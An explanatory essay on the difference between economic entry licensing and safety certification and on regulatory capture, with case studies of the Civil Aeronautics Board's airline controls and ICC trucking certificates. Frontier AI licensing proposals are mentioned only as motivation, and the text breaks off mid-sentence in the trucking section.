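# Economic entry licensing and safety certification: two capture risks and the frontier AI proposals

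## Two kinds of government permission and two kinds of capture

Many activities are lawful only with the government's permission. A drug company in the United States may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and for decades an airline could not open a route between states without a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). Lawmakers call such permissions licences, permits, certificates or approvals, but the name does not reliably show what the regulator examines. Scholars of regulation have long worried that regulated firms end up controlling how such systems are run, a problem they call regulatory capture. The same worry now applies to AI, because of proposals since 2023 to license frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

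An economic entry licence is permission to serve a market, which the regulator grants only after finding that the market needs another supplier. Under the usual American test, called "public convenience and necessity", applicants had to show that the public needed the new service. The same regulator often also controls prices, routes or output. Safety certification is permission that a regulator grants when a product or activity, such as an aircraft design, meets a safety standard, however many others already meet it.

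In approval regulation, the strictest form of certification, the firm must run prescribed tests and may not sell until the regulator accepts the results. The encyclopedia article *Government Regulation* calls case-by-case permission "individualized screening" and gives the FDA's rules on food additives as its example. It distinguishes screening from the rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) write and enforce. Under screening, an official reviews each product and can refuse it, whereas a general rule binds a whole industry at once.

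The regulator asks either whether the market needs another supplier or whether the product meets the safety standard. It can reject an excellent service under the first test if the market already has enough suppliers. The second test doesn't consider demand, so an unremarkable product with little demand can still pass. An airline regulated by the CAB had to pass both tests, since it needed a certificate for the route and certified aircraft to fly on it.

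### Six questions for any permit

Real permits often mix the two kinds. The table lists six questions that help distinguish them, with the expected answers for a pure case of each.

| Question | Entry licence | Safety certification |
|---|---|---|
| Must the applicant prove need? | Yes | No, only that the product meets the standard |
| Does the regulator limit the number of licences? | Yes, by a fixed number or by refusals | No |
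| May rivals oppose an application? | Yes, on the ground that they already serve the market | Not on that ground |
| Does the regulator control prices or output? | Often | No |
| How heavy is the fixed cost of compliance for a small firm? | Mostly the cost of legal proceedings | Tests, specialist staff and records, which can be very costly |
| Who makes the technical judgement, and who pays them? | The regulator, judging the state of the market | The regulator's staff, an outside body or the applicant's own employees |

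The marks of an entry licence are proof of need, a limit on numbers, objections from rivals and price control. A permit with none of these may still do harm, and the remaining questions are meant to identify that harm. A fixed cost does not grow with sales, so a firm with few customers has to recover all of it from those few. Who makes the technical judgement matters because regulators often let the applicant's employees or outside bodies make safety findings for them. An engineer who certifies her own employer's product is in a different position from a civil servant, even if both apply the same written standard.

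### When a firm will apply

A simple calculation shows how each kind of permission affects a newcomer. Let p be the chance that the regulator grants permission, V the firm's profit if it enters, and F the cost of applying, which the firm pays whether or not it succeeds. The firm applies if pV is greater than F.

Suppose approval is worth V = $200 million to a firm and applying costs F = $50 million (the numbers are invented). If the chance of approval is p = 0.5, the firm expects $100 million from applying, twice the cost, so it applies. If p = 0.02, it expects only $4 million and doesn't apply. The break-even chance is F/V, here one in four. Because the discouraged firm never files, the regulator doesn't have to refuse it, and the firm doesn't appear in the regulator's refusal statistics.

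Entry licensing lowers p for every newcomer. Officials refuse applicants because existing firms already meet the demand, so a better product does little to raise an applicant's chances. Certification raises F and makes p depend on quality. Suppose a firm with a sound product has p = 0.9 and a firm with an unsound one has p = 0.1. At the same V and F as before, the sound firm expects $180 million and applies, while the unsound firm expects $20 million and does not, so the requirement deters the unsound firm before officials review any application.

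Now suppose the sound firm is small, with a V of $50 million. It expects to gain $45 million from applying, which is less than the cost of applying, so it too stays out, although its product would very probably have passed. A costly test therefore sorts firms by size as well as by quality, and most of the argument about safety rules and competition is about how much it does of each.

V also depends on the permit. If few firms hold licences, each earns a rent, meaning income above what it would earn in a competitive market, and each additional licence reduces that rent. Established firms therefore have an interest in the p and F that newcomers face.

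### Why firms might want regulation, and why they might want less of it

The Chicago economist George Stigler built a general theory on that stake in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He wrote that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...". An industry can seek four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and help in fixing prices. Stigler asked why an industry strong enough to get cash so often asks for something else. His example was the quota on imported oil. By his figures, the quota cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, and the industry would have been just as happy with half that sum in cash. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery, and the quota let them avoid this. He therefore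 hypothesized that every industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry.

Stigler argued that when a rule takes a little from each of millions of people, none of them loses enough to justify the effort of studying it, let alone campaigning against it, while the industry that gains can offer a political party votes and money. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had admitted no new trunk airline since 1938, and to the federal insurer of bank deposits, which he said had used its power over new banks to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 percent.

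Stigler's statistical evidence gave his thesis only limited support. For eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians, he tried to predict the year in which each state first required a licence, using the size of the occupation and its concentration in large cities. Nine coefficients were statistically significant and had the expected sign, but more than half were not significant, and Stigler himself called the results "not robust". The test also complicates the distinction between the two kinds of permission. A barber's licence is in form a certificate of competence with no limit on numbers, yet Stigler counted it as a barrier to entry because practising without one is a crime. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists five core weaknesses in the article and puts overclaiming first, with the sentence about acquired regulation as the main example. Carrigan and Coglianese point out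 in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though later writers attributed it to him.

Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* gives an example of a rule that Stigler's theory could not explain as a favour to producers: electric utilities had to charge the same rate to a house beside the grid and to one 500 miles away. Sam Peltzman took up the problem in "Toward a More General Theory of Regulation", the main paper at a Chicago conference in January 1976. In his model, the regulator needs the support of several groups and trades them off against one another, so producers get less than a cartel would take and some customers share the gains. Low prices for a favoured group of customers therefore do not rule out capture, because they may be part of the bargain that keeps newcomers out.

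The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought capture theory misguided. In the late 1970s he sent his students into government agencies to test it, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, a page on the 1980 book of that name which came out of the work. Wilson's own scheme, as Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, describes it, classifies a change of policy by whether it concentrates or disperses the costs and the benefits. That yields four kinds of politics, which a teaching table, Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, sets out with examples:

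- Client politics arises where a few gain and the many pay, as with spending on rivers and harbours.
- Entrepreneurial politics arises where the many gain and a few pay, as when a legislature closes a tax loophole.
- Interest-group politics sets one concentrated interest against another, as in telecommunications.
- Majoritarian politics spreads both gains and costs widely, as with a general increase in welfare payments.

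Entry licensing looks like client politics, because each licence holder gains a good deal and each customer pays a little. Safety certification looks more like entrepreneurial politics, because the public gains some protection and a handful of firms pay for the tests. If that is right, licence holders should defend their regulator, while firms under a safety regulator should resist the law and, if it passes, try to make compliance cheaper once public attention has moved on.

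Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, have names for both outcomes. They define capture as an industry steadily turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. In entry-barrier capture, which is the kind Stigler had in mind, established firms obtain or keep rules that shut out rivals. In corrosive capture, regulated firms weaken the rules or their enforcement. Carpenter and Moss mention, as plausible cases of corrosive capture, rulings from the 1990s and early 2000s in which two federal banking regulators exempted the institutions they supervised from state mortgage laws.

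Firms can capture regulators through campaign contributions, pressure on politicians and the prospect of industry jobs for helpful officials. They can also benefit from what the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which officials come to share the industry's outlook and sincerely think that they serve the public by adopting its agenda. Carpenter and Moss expect cultural capture to do more to weaken rules than to build entry barriers, because all firms can agree on a message of lower costs, while a barrier divides those inside from those outside. In the same book's concluding chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they judge that pressure to reduce regulation is "probably now considerably more common" than pressure to expand it. This is an informed impression from the book's case studies and the wider literature, and nobody has counted the cases.

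### Safety rules as a weapon against rivals

The main objection to this argument is that it separates the two permissions too sharply. A firm that wants to get rid of competitors may be able to use an expensive safety standard instead of a law requiring proof of public need.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when such a strategy is profitable. They imagine a large firm that sets the price and a fringe of small firms that follow it. The large firm can take some step, a, that raises the fringe's production costs and perhaps its own. Its profit is px − C(x, a), where p is now the market price, x its output and C its cost. It can sell only what buyers demand beyond the fringe's supply, so x = D(p) − S(p, a), where D is total demand and S is the fringe's supply. As a rises, the small firms supply less at any given price and the market price goes up. The strategy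 is profitable if, at the large firm's original output, the market price rises by more than the firm's average cost does.

Suppose a large firm asks for a rule that adds $4 to the cost of each unit for small firms and $1 for itself. If the price rises by $2, the large firm gains $1 on every unit it sells. If customers can switch to alternatives and the price rises by only 50 cents, it loses 50 cents per unit. Raising rivals' costs has advantages over predatory pricing, where a firm sells at a loss in the hope of ruining a rival, because the profit comes at once and the rival need not leave the market. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals and cost the large firm almost nothing.

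The theory of raising rivals' costs fits certification imperfectly, because a test programme is largely a fixed cost. It doesn't change the cost of producing one more unit, so a small firm that stays in the market has no reason to produce less. It reduces competition by pushing firms out or keeping them from entering. Salop and Scheffman allow for this. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the older theory concentrated on variable costs, and they work out the range of fixed costs over which the strategy is profitable. Others reject these theories altogether. *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, a 1990 critique from the Cato Institute, argues that they are no more valid than the theory of predatory pricing, which by then had few defenders.

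The best-known empirical study is "Predation through Regulation" (1987), by the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas, which examines the rules of OSHA and the EPA. From statistical associations, they concluded that these workplace and environmental rules hurt wages and profits more at small firms and in industries in the Southern states. They called regulation a "predatory device" for enriching some firms at the expense of others. They argued that the unequal effects were not an innocent by-product of the pursuit of safety, because the agencies enforced the rules in ways that made the inequality worse than it had to be, and Congress showed no interest in reform despite mounting evidence that both agencies were inefficient.

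Their finding about burdens should be judged separately from their conclusion about predation. It is plausible that compliance costs can favour large firms, though this does not hold everywhere. Pashigian, in *How Large and Small Plants Fare Under Environmental Regulation*, observed that small plants might have the advantage if inspectors visit them less often and look less closely. Predation is a claim about purpose, and Carpenter and Moss object that a correlation cannot establish it. They make the same objection to W. Kip Viscusi's reading of OSHA's cotton dust standard. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes once they had paid to comply, and Viscusi inferred that they valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. They may have, but inertia, the general difficulty of changing American law and public support for the rule would all have produced the same silence.

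Stigler's study of state limits on truck weight gives the objection stronger support. The limits had a legitimate purpose, since heavy trucks damage roads, but railways also had reason to favor them because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. In data from the early 1930s, Stigler found higher limits in states with better roads, as the protective purpose would suggest, but also in states with more trucks on farms and in states where railway hauls were long and trucks posed less of a threat. Together the three factors accounted for about half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where the effect of road quality was statistically weak. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway, even though a given load does the same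 damage to the road in either case.

A technical standard can therefore be used against competitors, and in that case the text of the rule makes this clear. Most safety rules contain no such evidence. Peltzman's later view, that rules that do good on balance can still hurt competition, seems the fairest. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his two examples. Large firms can bear the cost of proving to the FDA that drugs are safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the costs of the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market.

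Carpenter has shown, in a model of product approval, that large firms can have an advantage even when nobody has captured the regulator.

The objection narrows the distinction but does not remove it. If the barrier is the cost of certification, F, a government can lower it for small firms by paying for tests or scaling the fees, without changing the safety standard. But when an applicant is refused because the market already has enough suppliers, the rule is meant to exclude new firms, so a subsidy will not change the decision.

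### What would count as proof

Stigler held that one should deduce the intended effects of a policy from its actual effects. By that method capture is almost impossible to miss. Any regulation moves income around, so a search for winners will always find some, and the economist Roger Noll warned that the reasoning comes close to tautology. Carpenter and Moss ask for three things instead:

1. a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
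2. a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. action by the industry, with intent, that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither a motive nor a good quotation satisfies the third requirement. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come round to the railways' view with age. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but it shows only what one interested man expected the commission to do. The Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band was another textbook case of capture, supposedly a favour to existing stations. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and, as Moss and Carpenter report, found essentially no evidence of capture,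 since every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

Proving entry-barrier capture requires evidence of three things. The first is that excluding newcomers hurt customers without improving safety. Harm to customers could be shown, for instance, by comparing prices with those in a similar market outside the regulator's reach. The second is a change that favoured incumbents, such as a run of refusals or a new test that addresses no hazard. The third is a link between the incumbents and that change, shown by letters, testimony or lobbying records. Carpenter and Moss think that, of American cases, the CAB's control of airline entry comes closest to meeting the full standard, but even there they find intent and effect hard to prove.

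Evidence of corrosive capture would include a shift below the protection that the statute promised or that a careful weighing of costs and benefits would support. Tests might become weaker, inspections fewer, or safety findings left to the firms themselves, and the record would have to show that the firms pressed for the change. Innocent explanations are harder to rule out here. Nolan McCarty's work on complex industries shows that a regulator that depends on firms for information may seem to favour them while doing the best it can for the public. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many people thought the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, had been captured. Christopher Carrigan found that industry influence was real, but that voters and legislators had pushed in the same direction and had given the agency aims that may not have been compatible.

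Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring proof of intent will leave some real capture undetected. They accept this risk because they think false diagnoses are now the more common error. When policy has clearly shifted but there is no evidence that the industry influenced the change, capture remains a reasonable suspicion.

Even proven capture varies in degree, as Carpenter and Moss note, citing Stephen Breyer's *Regulation and Its Reform* (1982). Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its ordinary costs and C the loss due to capture. In the simplest case, capture is weak if B − K − C is still positive, and strong if C makes it negative. If B = 100 and K = 60, the regulation is worth repairing when C is 10 but does more harm than good when C is 50. Repealing a strongly captured entry barrier may be enough. For a safety regulator that firms have badly weakened, Carpenter and Moss suggest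 replacing the agency and its rules with something stricter, since repeal would remove the protections that remain.

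## Airline routes and fares under the Civil Aeronautics Board

For forty years, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which American airlines could fly between which cities and how much they could charge. Congress repealed most of this entry-licensing system in 1978. A few airlines had avoided the board's control by flying only within one state, and their fares suggest what the others might have charged without it.

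### The certificate and the hearing

Congress set up the system in the *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938), at a time when airlines and officials both feared that competition would ruin a young industry. The Act created a five-member Civil Aeronautics Authority, which a reorganisation in 1940 turned into the CAB. Opening a new route took four steps:

1. The airline applied in writing for a certificate of public convenience and necessity.
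2. The Authority gave public notice, and any interested person could file a protest. Airlines already on the route could therefore oppose the newcomer.
3. The Authority held a public hearing.
4. It issued the certificate if it found the applicant "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service and found that the public convenience and necessity required it. Otherwise it had to refuse.

Existing airlines got much easier terms. An airline that had flown continuously since May 14, 1938 only had to apply within 120 days and prove that fact, unless its service had been inadequate and inefficient. Each certificate named the cities the airline could serve, and the airline could not abandon a route without the Authority's consent.

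Every airline also had to file its fares, charge exactly what it had filed and give thirty days' notice before changing them. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, point out that a 1934 law had concentrated on maximum rates, while the 1938 Act also gave the regulator power over minimum fares. Unlike a maximum fare, which protects passengers from a monopolist, a minimum fare mainly protects airlines from competition with each other.

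The same Act provided for an ordinary safety certificate, which makes it easy to compare the two kinds of permission.

| Question | Certificate of public convenience and necessity | Air carrier operating certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Must the applicant prove need? | Yes | No, only that it can operate safely |
| Does the regulator limit the number? | No fixed number, but it can refuse for lack of need | No |
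| May rivals oppose an application? | Yes, by protest before a public hearing | The Act gives them no such right |
| Does the regulator control prices or output? | Fares and routes, but not the number of flights | No |
| What does it cost a small firm? | Mainly the cost of proving need against opposition | Adequate equipment and the ability to run it safely |
| Who makes the judgement? | The Authority | The Authority, after an investigation |

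The economic certificate had all the features of an entry licence. But Congress called for competition "to the extent necessary to assure the sound development" of air transport, and did not order the Board to keep newcomers out. The Board had to decide how much competition was necessary.

### Forty years without a new trunk airline

Among its first decisions, in March 1940, the Authority let Northwest Airlines fly between the Twin Cities and Duluth but refused permission for other routes in Wisconsin, Minnesota and Michigan (*Civil Aeronautics Journal*, 1940). It also turned down Condor Air Lines, which had claimed the right to fly between Alameda and Monterey as an existing operator.

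Sixteen airlines received certificates for the main interstate routes as existing operators and became known as the trunk airlines. The Board never admitted another. *Airline Deregulation*, a paper published by the conservative Heritage Foundation before the 1978 reform, reports that seventy-nine airlines had applied for trunk certificates since 1950, often offering lower fares, and that the Board had granted none. The count excludes firms too discouraged to apply. Meanwhile, the miles flown by paying passengers had grown to more than 240 times their 1938 level, so a lack of demand can hardly explain forty years of refusals.

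The Board did allow limited entry. The Heritage Foundation counted eighty-six airlines that had joined the industry since 1938 without trunk certificates. During and just after the Second World War, the Board licensed "local service" airlines for smaller towns, but it kept them largely off routes where they would compete with the trunks. Borenstein and Rose report that by 1978 they still carried less than 10 percent of domestic traffic. Other companies used a loophole for unscheduled flights. The North American Airlines group used it to run cheap flights that were effectively scheduled, and grew larger and more profitable than some of the small trunks before the Board revoked its right to operate in 1955.

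The trunks also needed permission to compete with each other. A trunk that wanted to enter a route had to show that it would not harm the airline already there. In 1958 a single airline carried at least 90 percent of the traffic on 23 of the hundred largest routes, and two airlines together did so on another 57. The courts accepted that a route had room for only so many airlines. In *E. Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1959), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, recalled that the rule requiring a joint hearing for rival applicants came from broadcasting, where two stations may be unable to share a frequency. Courts had extended it to airlines whose applications excluded each other only "as a matter of economic fact". Two airlines can physically fly the same route, so their applications excluded each other only if the Board thought there were not enough passengers for both.

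### Empty seats and the agreements to cut flights

Under the 1938 Act, no certificate could restrict an airline's schedules or equipment. The airlines could not compete on fares, so they competed by adding flights.

In an invented example, two airlines share a route with 1,000 passengers a day. The fare is $50, and each flight has 150 seats and costs $2,000. Each airline attracts passengers in proportion to its flights. If both run four flights a day, each takes in $25,000, spends $8,000 and earns $17,000. If one adds a fifth flight, it attracts five-ninths of the passengers and its profit rises to about $17,800. Its rival then does the same, and both earn $15,000. Each adds a sixth flight for the same reason, after which both earn $13,000 and 44 percent of the seats are empty. A seventh flight would lower the profit of the airline that added it.

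The economists George Douglas and James Miller described this process in 1974. In Borenstein and Rose's account of the argument, most of the passengers on an extra flight come from a rival. The incentive to add flights was probably stronger than in the example, because the airline with most of the flights on a route seemed to attract more than its proportional share of passengers. When the Board raised fares to restore profits, airlines added still more flights, and the higher fares went toward the cost of flying emptier aircraft.

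The Board made this competition more expensive by refusing to let airlines with older, slower aircraft charge less, which gave airlines a strong reason to buy new models. By the early 1970s the trunks and other regulated airlines were filling fewer than half their seats.

The Board responded by restricting competition further. It largely stopped considering applications for major new routes, a policy that became known as the route moratorium. From 1971 it also approved agreements under which American, TWA and United cut their flights on some transcontinental routes. The Board could not have ordered such cuts itself. But the 1938 Act let airlines file agreements with one another to regulate schedules or prevent "wasteful competition", and required the Board to approve any it did not find unlawful or contrary to the public interest. Approval exempted the airlines from antitrust law.

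In the example, an agreement to return to four flights each raises each airline's profit from $13,000 to $17,000. It also saves real resources, because the same passengers travel on eight flights instead of twelve. But passengers have fewer departures and still pay $50 unless the Board lowers the fare. Allowing price competition would have reduced the same waste by removing the high margins that made half-empty flights worth running.

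### What passengers paid

In 1965 Michael Levine compared the route between Los Angeles and San Francisco with the one between Boston and Washington, which is only 59 miles longer. The lowest fare between Boston and Washington, where the Board controlled entry and fares, was $24.65. Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA), which flew only within California, charged $11.43 on the same type of propeller aircraft and $13.50 on a jet.

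William Jordan of the University of California, Los Angeles, made a broader comparison between California and the Northeast. He concluded that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32 to 47 percent lower without the Board, according to *Trends* (1973), a report in the libertarian magazine Reason. *Trends* noted that he had used a rather limited set of cases.

California's better weather and less crowded airports might account for some of the gap with the Northeast. Fares on the Los Angeles to San Francisco route partly address this possibility, because airlines under the Board's control flew it in the same weather as PSA. *The Effects of Airline Regulation* (1984), an article from the free-market educational foundation FEE, reports that PSA entered at less than half the fares of TWA, Western and United, and that the Board then let them cut theirs.

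The California airlines did not save money through weaker safety rules either. The California Public Utilities Commission (1968) explained that the federal aviation agency's authority over safety also covered flights within a state. The commission had some power over fares but used it little. La Mond (1976) records that it gained power over entry too in September 1965, so the comparison with an almost unregulated market holds only before then.

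In 1972, Theodore Keeler took a different approach, using a model of what it costs to fly passengers over different distances to estimate competitive fares for thirty major interstate routes. He checked the model against the California routes, where it came within about 3 percent of actual fares. Interstate fares in 1968 were between 20 and almost 100 percent above his estimates, and the excess generally grew with distance. By his estimates, competition would have cut those fares by between a sixth and a half, a range that includes Jordan's. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the study in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible in the United States*. It found Keeler's methods generally valid and extended them to 1969 through 1974.

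Empty seats explain part of the difference. From 1960 to 1965 the California airlines filled more than 71 percent of their seats, over 15 percentage points more than the trunks. If a flight costs the same either way, filling 56 percent of the seats instead of 71 raises the cost per passenger by about 27 percent. That increase is too small to explain by itself why a ticket from Boston to Washington cost about twice as much as one from Los Angeles to San Francisco.

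Fares after 1978 are harder to interpret than supporters of deregulation often suggest. Borenstein and Rose calculate that the average inflation-adjusted fare per mile fell by 2.0 percent a year in the decade after the reform. It had fallen by 2.1 percent a year in the decade before, so the later decline alone is little evidence that deregulation lowered fares.

A better comparison uses the Board's own fare formula, which the Department of Transportation still updates for changes in costs and productivity. In 2011 actual fares were about 26 percent below the formula, which suggests a gain to passengers of roughly $31 billion that year. But the formula is based on airlines filling 55 percent of their seats, and by 2011 they filled 83 percent. Adjusting for this lowers the formula fare by 27 percent and removes the entire gain. The formula also gives full coach fares, and actual coach fares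 in 1977 already averaged about 15 percent below it.

The adjustment for full aircraft probably goes too far, because it assumes that airlines would have filled their seats under the old system, when fixed fares had encouraged them to fly half empty. But a reformed Board might have found better rules, and nobody can know what fares it would have set in 2011. The pattern of fares across routes is better evidence than the average. After 1978, fares fell more on long routes than on short ones, as one would expect if Keeler was right that the excess grew with distance. The benefits were uneven, and almost a third of economy passengers in 2011 paid more than the formula fare.

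### Who gained from the Board's control

Carpenter and Moss consider this the American case closest to proven entry-barrier capture, and much of the evidence supports them. The airlines had wanted the 1938 law. The Board excluded newcomers for decades and approved agreements among established airlines to reduce service. The California comparison suggests that passengers paid for this without getting safer flights.

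Keeler found that the airlines made roughly normal returns on their capital, although in the simplest version of the theory a protected industry should earn a rent. The economist Alfred Kahn had explained why in 1971. If regulation stops the price from falling, he wrote, competition "will tend to raise cost to the level of price". The airlines spent much of the potential rent on extra flights, new aircraft and better service. Some passengers valued these things, but Douglas and Miller estimated that, except on fairly short monopoly routes, the airlines flew with more empty seats than the value of passengers' time justified.

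Employees also shared in the gains from regulation. Estimates based on wage changes after 1978 put their gain at 10 to 15 percent of pay, though Borenstein and Rose note an argument that this is too low because unions kept much of their strength after the reform. Pilots did particularly well, because Congress had set a minimum for their pay in the 1938 Act and safety rules made certified crews hard to replace during a strike.

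The Board also used valuable routes to reward airlines for serving unprofitable ones, so residents of some smaller places gained at the expense of other travellers. This seems to fit Peltzman's theory, in which a regulator divides the benefits among several groups, better than the idea of a cartel run for shareholders. The Board could still have been captured, because an industry can win protection and then waste most of its value. The capacity agreements look like an attempt to recover some of the value the airlines had wasted.

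The evidence about motive is mixed. Officials had their own reasons for limiting competition, including national defence and the fear of instability. A 1935 federal report called it "a piece of folly" to let half a dozen airlines struggle on a route that could support one good service. Officials who believed this would have refused many of the same applications without pressure from the airlines.

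The Board's last years count against any claim that the airlines controlled it permanently. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings that publicised the contrast with California, and his subcommittee published its findings as *Civil Aeronautics Board practices and procedures* (1975). The Board had also angered many young travellers by phasing out youth discounts. In 1976, under John Robson, it began to approve more discount fares and charter flights. Kahn became chairman in 1977 and went further, giving airlines much more freedom over fares before Congress changed the law.

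Most airlines opposed deregulation at first. An airline association forecast that deregulation would threaten service on hundreds of routes, partly because a computer simulation had classed more than 370 of them as unprofitable. The GAO found the forecast questionable. The association had not properly credited routes with the revenue they generated, and two or more airlines already provided substantial service without a subsidy on many of the supposedly unprofitable routes.

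The industry's opposition then split. The Airline Deregulation Act, *Public Law 95-504* (1978), made it national policy to rely on "actual and potential competition" and to encourage new airlines. Congress phased out the Board's remaining powers over entry and fares and closed it by 1985. By 1984, forty-seven new airlines had joined the roughly two dozen established ones. Many failed quickly, and only seven of those that began interstate service in these years were still flying in 1990. The Board's defenders could cite these failures as the instability they had feared, but by then passengers had a choice of airlines that the Board would never have licensed.

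### Safety rules after 1978

Congress could abolish the Board without abolishing safety regulation because it had already moved safety regulation to a separate agency. In 1958 it gave responsibility for airworthiness and flight safety to a new Federal Aviation Agency, later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and left the Board with economic regulation and accident investigation. The 1978 Act removed the economic controls and left the FAA's safety powers in place.

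Part of the old economic certificate survived too. The U.S. Code (2017) still requires the Secretary of Transportation to find an airline "fit, willing, and able" before it may operate. For foreign routes, the Secretary must also find that the service is consistent with the public convenience and necessity. A new domestic airline therefore does not have to show that the country needs another airline.

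Many people worried that price competition would lead airlines to save money on maintenance, or that inexperienced newcomers would have more accidents. Airline accident rates continued their long decline after 1978. That doesn't show whether deregulation affected safety, because aircraft and navigation were also improving, and accident rates might have fallen even faster under the old system. Borenstein and Rose reviewed the research, including earlier work by Rose and a 1993 study by Kanafani, Keeler and Sathisan, and found little evidence that economic and safety regulation had significantly affected each other. Because the FAA kept its powers, this research covers only airlines that were free to compete on price but still had to meet federal safety standards.

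## Trucking licences under the Interstate Commerce Commission

Trucking firms, like airlines, needed a certificate of public convenience and necessity to carry most goods between states. They sold certificates to each other often enough to leave a record of prices, which shows roughly how much rent buyers expected to earn with a certificate. Economists have to infer the value of an airline licence less directly, from fares, profits and wages.

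Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to regulate the railways, where the main worry was monopoly. Trucking consisted of many small firms, and almost anyone with a truck could enter the business. The number of trucks grew from 700 in 1904 to more than 600,000 in 1918 (Federal Bar Association, 2015). Many states limited entry and regulated rates until the Supreme Court took away their power over interstate trucking in 1925. During the Depression, unemployed people went into trucking, and rates fell.

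The railways were losing freight to trucks. The economist Thomas Gale Moore writes in Econlib that the Motor Carrier Act of 1935 followed persistent lobbying by state regulators, the ICC and especially the railways. Large trucking firms wanted controls too. Until 1935 the National Industrial Recovery Act let the trucking industry write its own rules restricting competition. When the Supreme Court struck down that law, the American Trucking Associations (ATA), the main trade body, changed its position on federal legislation, according to the Cato Institute. This history comes close to the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss ask for, although much of the pressure came from a rival industry.

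### What a certificate allowed

A carrier that had operated continuously since June 1, 1935 did not have to prove that the public needed its service, but the ICC demanded detailed records of past service. It granted fewer than a third of about 89,000 applications from existing carriers, and placed considerable limits on the licences it granted.

Newcomers faced a test that the ICC set out in 1936. Breen (1982), in *Regulatory Reform and the Trucking Industry*, a study by an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, lists what an applicant had to show:

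1. The service would meet a public need.
2. Existing service was inadequate.
3. The new service would not harm existing carriers.

Any interested party could protest an application. The third condition worked against the best applicants, because a carrier with lower prices or better service would take business from existing firms. *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking*, an article Kafoglis wrote in the late 1970s while working for the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability, makes this point. Even when there was a gap in service, the ICC sometimes refused the newcomer and gave the chance to an existing certificate holder that said it would like to carry the goods.

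Certificates could be narrow. A carrier licensed to haul tiles from one city to another often could not legally carry anything on the way back. If a carrier licensed between Cleveland and Buffalo bought the right to go from Buffalo to Pittsburgh, it had to send freight from Cleveland to Pittsburgh through Buffalo, although the direct road was much shorter. In one case, the ICC had let an existing carrier haul only certain commodities between given points, and the Supreme Court accepted the limits on where the carrier could go (opinion reproduced by FindLaw).

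Another case concerned whether dressed poultry, such as a plucked chicken, was an agricultural commodity. The 1935 Act exempted agricultural commodities, but not products manufactured from them. According to FindLaw's summary, three carriers complained that a competitor, Frozen Food Express, was hauling dressed poultry without a certificate for it, and the ICC ordered the company to stop. The Supreme Court ruled for Frozen Food Express in 1956.

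### Setting rates together

A carrier had to file its rates thirty days before they took effect, and competitors could inspect them. If another trucker or a railway protested, the ICC normally suspended the new rate while it investigated. Most truckers set their rates jointly through rate bureaus. In 1948 Congress exempted this joint rate-setting from antitrust law by passing the Reed-Bulwinkle Act over President Truman's veto.

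A carrier could still file a lower rate on its own, but the procedure gave it little reason to. Suppose it wanted to charge $90 for a shipment when the bureau's rate was $100. It would send the proposal to the bureau, which would tell the other members and give them time to decide whether to match it. They could all be charging $90 on the day the cut took effect, so the first carrier would earn $10 less per shipment and gain few customers.

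Kafoglis reports that the ICC judged whether rates were too high mostly by the operating ratio, meaning costs divided by revenue. If it regarded 95 percent as reasonable, a carrier with costs of $95 could justify revenue of $100, and one with costs of $190 could justify $200. The second carrier's profit would be twice as large, so the rule did little to reward efficiency.

### Rates for exempt farm goods

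The farm exemption let economists compare regulated and unregulated freight within the same country. In *Interstate Commerce Com'n v. Allen E. Kroblin, Inc* (1953), the ICC tried to stop a carrier from hauling dressed poultry without a certificate. The federal court in Iowa held that fresh-dressed poultry was exempt, and the higher courts let the ruling stand (Snitzler and Byrne, *Interstate Trucking of Fresh and Frozen Poultry under Agricultural Exemption*). Frozen fruits and vegetables came under the exemption in 1956. Snitzler and Byrne interviewed food processors for the Department of Agriculture and found that truck rates had fallen since the change (*Interstate Trucking of Frozen Fruits and Vegetables under Agricultural Exemption*).

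Moore puts rates for exempt products 20 to 40 percent below the rates for the same products when the ICC controlled them. Regulated rates for cooked poultry were nearly 50 percent higher than unregulated rates for fresh dressed poultry. Cooked and fresh poultry may not cost exactly the same to carry, so the comparison of the same products over time is more convincing. But it can't separate the effect of free entry from the effect of free pricing, because the exemption removed entry and price controls at once.

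### The price of a certificate

A buyer should be willing to pay as much for a certificate as the extra profit it will bring, after discounting profits that arrive later. Breen writes the value as

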